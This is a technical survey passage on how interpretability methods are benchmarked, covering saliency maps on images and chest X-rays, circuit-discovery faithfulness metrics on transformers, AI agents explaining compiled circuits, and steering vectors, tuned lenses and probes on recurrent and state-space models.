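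Architecture made little difference to the quality of attribution maps in the linear problem. With moving shapes, the convolutional network's maps were better than the perceptron's, while the perceptron did relatively better when the shapes stayed in place. Accuracy did not reflect the difference on moving shapes with smoothed backgrounds, where the perceptron was 99.5 per cent accurate and the convolutional network 100 per cent. However, Clark and colleagues tested only one design of each type and made the moving shapes unusually visible so that the networks could learn the task.

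Most methods did worse on smoothed backgrounds than on random noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, inputs that have no relation to the label by themselves but help a network remove noise from other inputs. Suppose pixel 1 contains a signal plus noise, s + n, and pixel 2 contains only the noise, n. The label is the sign of s, and the network computes pixel 1 − pixel 2 = s, so it is always right. A gradient map gives the two pixels equal importance. By the XAI-TRIS standard, pixel 2 is a false positive because its value alone is unrelated to the label, so only half the map's importance counts as correct.

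But the network does use pixel 2. If s and n are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, setting pixel 2 to zero lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. The map describes the network correctly but scores only one half. Clark and colleagues chose their standard because people often expect highlighted pixels to be related to the answer. That is a reasonable concern if, for example, a doctor might read a highlighted area as a sign of disease. For a researcher who wants to know how the network works, the standard penalises some correct explanations.

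### Radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested attribution on a task where doctors might rely on it. They trained three convolutional architectures, DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4, on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including diseases and medical devices, on 668 test images. Three other radiologists then marked the same images to measure how closely experts agree.

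The study used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate is how often a map's brightest point falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can give different results. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

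Saporta and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three architectures, and four more methods on DenseNet121 alone. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. Overlap was 76.2 per cent lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1 per cent higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Small or irregular findings were the hardest to locate. The network detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point was on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Saporta and colleagues suspect that the method's coarse 14-by-14 grid is partly responsible.

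These numbers show that a doctor shouldn't use the maps to find a lesion's boundaries. The maps may still describe the networks correctly, because a network may rely on different parts of the image than a doctor does. For example, a network might detect a collapsed lung by the tube used to treat it. A correct map would then highlight the tube instead of the area the radiologist outlined, and it would count as a failure even though it revealed a serious fault in the network. Saporta and colleagues likewise note that poor agreement can come from the network, the attribution method or both, and that their results can't distinguish these cases. Running the same network on the image with the tube edited out would help to distinguish them.

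The maps are also harder to interpret as explanations because the map for each finding is an average of maps from ten saved versions of a network. Averaging improved overlap for all ten findings compared with the best single version, but an averaged map doesn't necessarily describe any one of those versions.

Grad-CAM agreed much better with radiologists in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* than in the X-ray study. Across 912 CT images, the average overlap was 0.72 and the hit rate was 0.91. The CT study used only one model, and the two studies differed in both images and network, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

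### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

The 2018 tests date from when convolutional networks dominated image classification, and later benchmarks have broadened the comparison. *OpenXAI* (2022) applies six attribution methods and eleven measures to various datasets and models. Li, Du and colleagues' M4 (2023), cited in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), compares methods across several measures, data types and models. M4 concentrates on faithfulness, meaning how well attribution scores match each input's effect on the output. A common benchmark makes results comparable, but their value depends on the quality of the measures.

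*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven newer models with different kinds of attention. The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. The table lists two scores for three of the methods: how often the map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object, and the share of the map's total importance that fell on the object itself.

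| Network | Gradient map | VarGrad | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.82, 0.44 | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.65, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.71, 0.39 | 1.00, 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.66, 0.38 | 0.92, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.27 |

The box is an easy target because the objects are large and central. A random point falls inside it about 61 per cent of the time, whereas a random map puts only 18 per cent of its importance on the object. Grad-CAM could so get a perfect box score on Swin-B even though almost half its importance lay outside the object. Grad-CAM did badly on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures. As with the X-rays, neither measure shows whether the network used the object or the background.

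Across the eight models, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the methods was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17. A ranking from a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to which method to use on a newer model. Architecture may not be the only cause of these differences, because the models also ranged in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

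Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT has two conflicting explanations. *HiLRP* (2026) says that the model has no final map of positions for Grad-CAM to use. Nishankar and colleagues found a 7-by-7 map, the same size as Swin's. They suggest instead that linear attention, a form of attention that takes less computation, spreads information across all positions. On 20 images, activity was indeed more even in EfficientViT's final map than in Swin's. The presence of the map rules out the first explanation, but two sizes of one model family are not enough to show that linear attention is the cause.

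Grad-CAM++ failed in a different way. It weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, and Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every position can affect every other, the denominator can approach zero and make the map unstable. They measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. On ViT-B/16, the average was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM, while on Swin-B, where attention is local, both scored about 0.2. A few extreme images account for much of the gap on ViT-B/16, where the median for Grad-CAM++ was only 2.03 in a second run on 100 images. That run used different software and gave an average of 0.27 for Grad-CAM on the same model, so even Grad-CAM's score depended heavily on the implementation.

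A popular measure of faithfulness was useless in this setting. It changes random groups of pixels and correlates the effect on the output with the pixels' attribution scores. The average correlation for every method on every model was between −0.072 and 0.085, which is small compared with the variation between images. *HiLRP* reports the same conclusion and exactly the same range, so the two papers may share data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

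Methods that only alter the input and observe the output are unaffected by missing or unusual internal parts. *Less is More* (2025) reports good results for one such method on a convolutional network, two vision transformers and two Mamba models. But networks also differ in how they respond to altered inputs. In *Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025), a vision transformer's confidence stayed high after 90 per cent of the input features were removed. If removing features hardly changes a network's confidence, the change in confidence is a poor way to tell good attribution maps from bad ones.

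A map can also change the output by introducing evidence that was not in the image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) used an optimiser to produce maps and applied them to completely black images. With no constraints on the optimiser, the maps made ResNet50 predict the target class 97.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 99.5 per cent for the vision transformer DeiT-Small and 100 per cent for ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network. One constraint reduced the rate to 0.1 per cent on all three. Another reduced it to 0.1 per cent on ResNet50 but left it at 95.2 per cent on VGG16, although both are convolutional networks.

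## Circuit discovery on transformers with known and unknown mechanisms

Circuit discovery scores the parts of a network, rather than the parts of an input as feature attribution does, to find a small set of components and connections that can produce one behaviour without the rest. Researchers use it mostly on language models, and they have tested it both on transformers with built-in mechanisms and on transformers whose mechanisms nobody designed.

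### How a circuit is scored

A transformer language model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). Its layers contain attention heads and small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), and the MLPs process each position in the text separately. Each component reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it, so researchers can draw the network as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

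The search starts with a behaviour. In the most studied example, which Sun and Toneva also used, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher pairs this sentence with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as one where Mary gives the apple. To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces every signal outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted sentence. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit carries the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

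Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, measure faithfulness as:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", and m(nothing) is its value when every signal has been replaced. If m is 3 for the full model and 2.4 for the circuit, and m(nothing) is −3, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9. Other studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token, and is 0 if those probabilities are identical.

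Researchers also choose the replacement values, which can come from another prompt (resampling), be averaged over many prompts, or be set to zero. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that changing this one setting can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### Removing edges or estimating their effects

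A graph with only 100 edges has about 10³⁰ subsets, which is too many to test. Automatic circuit discovery (ACDC), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), instead tests edges one at a time. It works from the output back towards the input, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the corrupted one and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently. It has to run the model for every edge, which is slow for large models.

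Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate that McCann tested, to all the edges at once. For an edge from component u to component v, Seth and colleagues give the score as:

score = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the output of u on the original sentence, x′_u is its output on the corrupted one, L is the task measure and x_v is the input of v. The researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and original activations, like the integrated gradients used for images.

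A small example shows how the three methods can disagree. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the corrupted one, and the next component computes min(A + B, 1). On the original sentence, that component outputs 1, and either A or B alone would be enough to produce this output.

| Method | What it measures | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | The slope at A + B = 2 is 0, so both edges score 0 | Neither edge |
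| ACDC | Removing A changes nothing, but removing B afterwards changes the output to 0 | B only |
| EAP-IG | The slope is 1 along half the path, so both edges score 1/2 | Both edges |

ACDC would have kept A instead if it had tested B first. Other methods, such as subnetwork probing (SP) and its version for edges, Edge-SP, learn a mask. The mask gives each edge or node a number, which training pushes towards a value for either keeping or removing that edge or node.

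### Transformers with a known mechanism

Faithfulness measures whether a circuit reproduces a behaviour. To check whether the network uses that circuit, a researcher needs a network whose mechanism is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) produces such networks by compiling programs into weights, without training.

One of the compiled programs computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The program first marks each token as x or not x, then averages the marks up to each position. The compiler draws these operations as a graph and works out which values each can take. It turns the marking step into an MLP and the averaging step into an attention head, assigns both to layers, and writes the weights. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, which has 14 dimensions in this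 network, 12 for the input and one each for the marks and the answer.

Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and their variables never share directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained ordinary-looking transformers to follow the compiled circuits. During training, they replaced a variable's value in the program with its value from a second input, did the same with the matching component of the network, and required the two outputs to agree. If the first input is c, x, a and the marks come from x, c, a, both the program and the network should output 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

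This doesn't stop the network from computing part of the answer elsewhere too. Gupta and colleagues found that it often did, so they penalized any change in the output when they swapped the activations of a component outside the circuit. With the penalty, components outside the circuit had little effect. The collection now has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task.

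The penalty still allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, because swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Setting the component to zero removes the constant. This may be why Gupta and colleagues found that replacing components outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. They accept that the circuits may instead not be entirely correct.

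Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the networks by how well each ranked true edges above false ones. ACDC did significantly better than plain EAP and both versions of SP. Testing on known circuits thus revealed a difference between ACDC and SP that was not clear in an earlier comparison, which had used less certain circuits that people worked out by hand. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good on these tasks, but 16 networks may be too few to detect a modest difference.

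They also noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because the networks were trained until they followed the circuit perfectly. That could explain the poor results for plain EAP. If so, the results are partly due to how the known mechanism was put into the network, and are weaker evidence of how EAP would do on an ordinary language model.

### The same methods on different models and tasks

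Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares methods on four pretrained language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. A fifth model, trained the same way as the InterpBench networks, has a known circuit for the Mary and John task.

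For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plotted faithfulness against size. Their circuit–model distance is the area between this curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is the best score. The table shows a selection of the results, all with resampled signals. Exact patching measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it. One version of EAP-IG averages gradients between two inputs, and the other averages them between two sets of internal activations.

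| Model and task | Random circuits | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, Mary and John | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.74 | not run | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Llama, easy science | 0.74 | not run | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
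| Llama, hard science | 0.74 | not run | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with inputs did best on average, but no method was best in every case. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but fell far behind on Qwen for the same task. On the model with the known circuit, exact patching ranked edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. They add that measuring each edge separately can't show what happens when several are removed together, as in the example with A and B.

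Exact patching failed on the known circuit but found very faithful circuits in GPT-2, so failing on one trained-in mechanism is not enough to rule a method out. This is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' view that their networks are a worst case, so a method that fails on them won't find faithful circuits in the most advanced language models. The result doesn't directly refute that view, because GPT-2 is a small, old model and the two scores measure different things.

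Some of the gaps in the table may be noise. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 questions, a small sample for distinguishing 0.09 from 0.14.

The distance also gives little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half the edges. If a method's circuits were useless up to 5 per cent of the edges and perfect from 10 per cent, its score would be about 0.07, which would look excellent in the table. This weighting may explain a conflicting result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). At the circuit sizes that ACDC chose, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the original accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99 per cent. Keeping the highest-scoring edges can leave disconnected pieces.

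*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, which produced better scores and new reversals. One entry scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the Mary and John task, its distance was 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen. Another entry kept only edges whose effect had a consistent sign across samples of the data. It scored 0.08 or less on eight combinations of model and task and 0.45 on the ninth, Llama with multiple-choice questions. Testing only on GPT-2 would not have revealed either method's weak result.

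The benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, is higher for circuits with components that help the model give the right answer. With integrated gradients, circuits made of whole nodes scored far lower than circuits made of edges on Llama's Mary and John task (0.42 against 2.08) but higher on its multiple-choice task (1.87 against 1.05). A score above 1 means the circuits, on average, favored the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such circuits may help improve performance, but they don't reproduce the model.

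### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

All these rankings are based on the assumption that the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this assumption by comparing circuits of exactly the same size. It uses ten InterpBench networks and four tasks on pretrained models with previously published circuits. Three tasks use GPT-2 Small: the Mary and John task, completing acronyms, and Greater-Than, in which a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" must end with a later year. The fourth, filling in the documentation of a Python function, uses a small attention-only model.

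They gave each circuit a faithfulness score and a behaviour score. Faithfulness was the negative of the KL divergence on 100 prompts. Behaviour was the share of answers on 100 other prompts that matched the full model's answers, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, they counted any later year as correct. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

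They began with pairs of circuits that did not come from a discovery method. To make them, they removed some edges or heads from a published or known circuit and added the same number from outside it. With resampled signals, faithfulness misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks. On Greater-Than, replacing signals with zeros raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent, which is worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other. Zeros sometimes did better than averages. When Geng and colleagues compared the published Mary and John circuit with edited versions, faithfulness misranked 3.9 per cent of the pairs with zeros and 33.9 per cent with averages.

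They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP 30 times on each task with different sets of prompts. The quality of the circuits depended heavily on the network. The table shows the average percentage for behaviour. The reference is the published circuit for the pretrained models and the known mechanism for the InterpBench networks.

| Task | Reference | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
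| Mary and John | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| InterpBench network 97 | 100.0 | 25.8 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| InterpBench network 2 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.4 |

Edge-SP did best on Greater-Than and very badly on acronyms. On InterpBench network 2, all four methods found circuits that reproduced the behaviour better than the known mechanism did, so reproducing the behaviour well doesn't show that a circuit matches the mechanism. The published circuit for Python documentation reproduced only about a third of the model's answers.

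Among pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four pretrained-model tasks, faithfulness with resampled signals ranked the worse circuit higher in 15.9 per cent of pairs for EAP, 24.4 per cent for EAP-IG, 20.6 per cent for ACDC and 13.2 per cent for Edge-SP. Most of these errors were small, with an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, where each circuit gave 300 answers (100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals), this amounts to about three to six answers. Chance could easily produce differences of this size.

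Some disagreement is also expected because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 per cent and "John" 49. One circuit gives 49 and 51, so it changes the answer, but its divergence from the full model is only 0.0008. Another gives 90 and 10, which keeps the answer but has a divergence of 0.49. The first circuit ranks higher on faithfulness and the second ranks higher on the behaviour score, and both rankings are correct. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the test with two scores based on the gap between right and wrong answers. The misranking rates were similar, at 16.4 and 17.6 per cent across the pairs from all methods.

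Their own explanation is context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs changes what the components compute. For example, a network might compute g·s + 0.2t and answer with the sign of the result. The signals s and t are each 1 or −1, and t matches s on 70 per cent of prompts. The signal g is 1 on every prompt, so the answer is always the sign of s. Circuit A keeps s, circuit B keeps t, and both leave out g.

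When the signals outside each circuit are replaced with those from another prompt, g is still 1, so A always gives the network's answer. B is right about half the time, because its s comes from the other prompt. When those signals are replaced with zeros, g becomes 0 and A outputs 0 on every prompt, while B outputs 0.2t and is right 70 per cent of the time. B then looks better, although A contains the signal that determines the answer. Setting g back to 1 would reverse the ranking.

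Geng and colleagues tried this kind of repair on 100 misranked pairs. They chose pairs whose behaviour scores differed by at least half a percentage point and for which faithfulness gave the same wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the original values of randomly selected signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of incoming signals was enough.

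The result shows that faithfulness can depend on a few signals outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that context distortion caused the original mistakes. With 50 attempts per pair, the search may reverse some rankings easily, so it matters how often it would also reverse rankings that were already correct. Restored signals can also supply part of the answer, which Geng and colleagues give as a reason not to use restoration as a new faithfulness score.

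The behaviour score has the same weakness as faithfulness, because Geng and colleagues measured it with resampled signals too. When faithfulness also used resampling, both scores came from the same kind of altered network, so their disagreement must come from the different measures, the different prompts or an interaction between these and the altered signals. The evidence against using zeros is much stronger. On InterpBench network 93, faithfulness with zeros ranked an edited circuit above the known mechanism in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and those edited circuits reproduced an average of 61 percentage points fewer answers. With resampling, the edited circuit ranked higher in only 1.1 per cent. If the components outside the known circuits add constants, zeros would remove those constants and cause this kind of error.

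### Whether two networks share a circuit

Researchers also compare circuits to learn whether an explanation of one network applies to another. The tie-breaking problem that Sheng and Fu found in their proof-writing transformers affects such comparisons. They compared a dense version of the network with one that had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. They measured the overlap between the two versions' top ten attention heads as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

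The overlap was 0.666 with a fixed tie-breaking rule and 0.028 with random tie-breaking. Many of the network's 1,024 heads had equal scores. If all the scores were equal, a rule that always took the first heads in the list would choose the same ten in both versions and give an overlap of 1, while random choices would give about 0.005. The high overlap therefore came largely from the order of the heads in the list.

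Sheng and Fu also compared groups of connections, sorted by layer and type. Here the overlap was 0.163, while a random baseline weighted by the connections' scores gave 0.155. The answer also depended on which networks they compared:

| Comparison | Overlap of connection groups | Overlap of heads, fixed tie rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% zeros | 0.287 | 0.608 |
| Dense and 50% zeros | 0.326 | 0.632 |
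| Dense and 90% zeros | 0.167 | 0.626 |
| Two seeds, both dense | 0.363 | 0.563 |
| Two seeds, both 75% zeros | 0.549 | 0.788 |
| Two seeds, both 90% zeros | 0.381 | 0.953 |

When compared by connection groups, networks that differed only in seed were more alike than networks that differed in sparsity. The head overlaps are harder to interpret because they all use the fixed tie rule. Even two extractions from the same network overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 at 75 per cent zeros.

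The definition of the circuit also mattered. For one of their three kinds of circuit, Sheng and Fu kept the highest-ranked components until the loss fell below a limit. They compared networks that had been trained differently before their final stage of training. Networks first trained on a full curriculum had the largest circuits under the strictest limit, but those first trained only on single-rule proofs had the largest under the looser limits. A claim that one network has a more compact mechanism than another could therefore depend on the limit chosen.

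One of their findings held up under a new intervention. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for the single rules. If these components combine the rules, removing them should harm only the combined proofs. In the sparse network, removing them reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94.0 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. Sheng and Fu also compared smaller groups of these components with similar components from elsewhere in the circuit. The results varied between tasks, so the evidence that the components specialise in combining rules is mixed.

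### From a circuit to an explanation

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. The other half of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests explanations more directly. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and a tool identifies the activations that store the carry. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but inserts the carry from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

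The best method on Llama, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the activations to swap. At the best layer, 65 per cent of its swaps gave the predicted answer. On Gemma, the same method reached only 35 per cent, while two simpler methods reached 44 per cent. Gemma also got only 65 per cent of additions right without any swaps. The predictions are specific enough that the successes are unlikely to be luck, but the failures may have happened because the tool found the wrong activations or because the models add in some other way.

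People usually work out such explanations by hand, which takes a long time. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents could do it. The researchers used the programs behind the networks to label what each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits does. An agent receives a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a role, writes code for an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails, up to three times.

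| Model behind the agent | Component's type correct | Quality of component's description | Network's task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

There were five types of component, and always choosing the most common one would score 0.44. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the descriptions, including their own. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades, and these agreed well with human grades on a sample. The three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed, but went wrong more often when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but about half its code failed to run.

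An agent can guess a network's task from the examples, so identifying the task is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. Claude Code named the task as often as their own agent did, but it ran an intervention on only 15 of the 31 circuits and never loaded the network for four of them.

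The agents ranked differently on a pretrained model. Khan and colleagues gave three of them a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, and people graded their descriptions of the components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activity matched the answer, even when removing the component had little effect.

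## Language-model tools on recurrent, state-space and untrained networks

Circuit discovery treats a language model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs, but recurrent and state-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory. Diffusion language models fill in a text over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. Researchers have applied tools developed on transformers to all of these models, and to transformers with random weights.

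### Where a model keeps earlier words

A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. An attention head compares the current token's query, a third vector, with the stored keys and reads mainly the values whose keys match best. The store grows with the text. A recurrent model instead keeps a state s of fixed size and updates it at every token. In a simple version:

sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

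Here xₜ comes from the current token, A sets how much of the old state is kept, and B sets how much the new token adds. If A = 0.5 and B = 1, the inputs 4, 0 and 2 produce states of 4, 2 and 3. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 also end in a state of 3, so the state no longer distinguishes the two sequences, whereas a transformer would still have access to all three tokens. In Mamba, a state-space model, the update depends on the current token, so some tokens change the state more than others. RWKV is another recurrent model.

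All these models have a residual stream, so a tool that only reads or changes that stream can run on any of them. A tool that inspects attention heads needs a substitute, and a tool that edits memory has to change the state instead of stored keys and values. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector pushes a model towards a behaviour. To make one, a researcher subtracts the average activation at some layer in examples without the behaviour from the average in examples with it:

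v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

While the model runs, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream at that layer. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text. They also compared RWKV-v5 7b with the transformer Llama-2-7b-chat. They used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as hallucination, survival instinct and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They expected the recurrent models to be easier to steer because their memory is compact.

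Steering had modest effects, which for many behaviours were slightly smaller in the recurrent models. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little effect on sycophancy in either. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 to some vectors, but more consistently. For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the effect at the layer where it was largest. This inflates the reported effects, and more so for models with more layers.

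Paulo and colleagues also computed steering vectors for the state, using the same formula with s in place of h. Adding the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, made it tell a story in French. One addition can be enough because the state carries it forward. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is because residual steering already changes the state. But in a linear state like the one above, the two changes would still add up, so some nonlinear step must also limit the combined effect.

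Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, steered inside the recurrent block by multiplying activations instead of adding to them. Since Mamba has no attention heads to steer, they derived a table of how strongly each token influences later ones and used it to look for bottlenecks in the flow of information. Amplifying activations there improved performance by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, however, they selected 668 of 768 candidate subspaces, so the edit is close to amplifying a whole layer. They also chose the multipliers that worked best on a general collection of text. The improvement is useful, but it is weak evidence that those subspaces were a bottleneck. They then retrained a modified Mamba that also performed better, but it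 combined seven changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens reads a prediction from a middle layer. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's last step early:

logit lens(h) = LayerNorm(h)W

LayerNorm rescales the activation, and W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Middle layers may encode information differently from the last one, so the tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

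tuned lens(h) = LayerNorm(Mh + b)W

Training adjusts M and b to bring the result close to the model's final prediction.

Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3b. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. This shows that a simple correction can extract a prediction from a middle layer, but it doesn't show that the later layers use that prediction.

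In Mamba's early layers, unlike in the other models, the lenses mostly returned the input token instead of a guess at the next one. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so a token's own vector tends to give that token a high score. The other models in the comparison use separate tables. The recurrent state alone doesn't explain the difference, because RWKV is also recurrent and its logit lens did much better in early layers. A comparison of only Mamba and a transformer would not have shown this.

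Paulo and colleagues also tested probes on Mamba and BTLM. They trained both models on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes on easy Alice questions and checked whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard Bob questions. A probe based on differences between averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two of the arithmetic tasks, its score was close to guessing for both models. They conclude that these tools largely work on recurrent models without modification, but they did not test circuit discovery.

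### Sparse autoencoders and a memory made of tables

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that McCann fitted to copies of Pythia, rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The list z has one entry per feature, usually many more than x has, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

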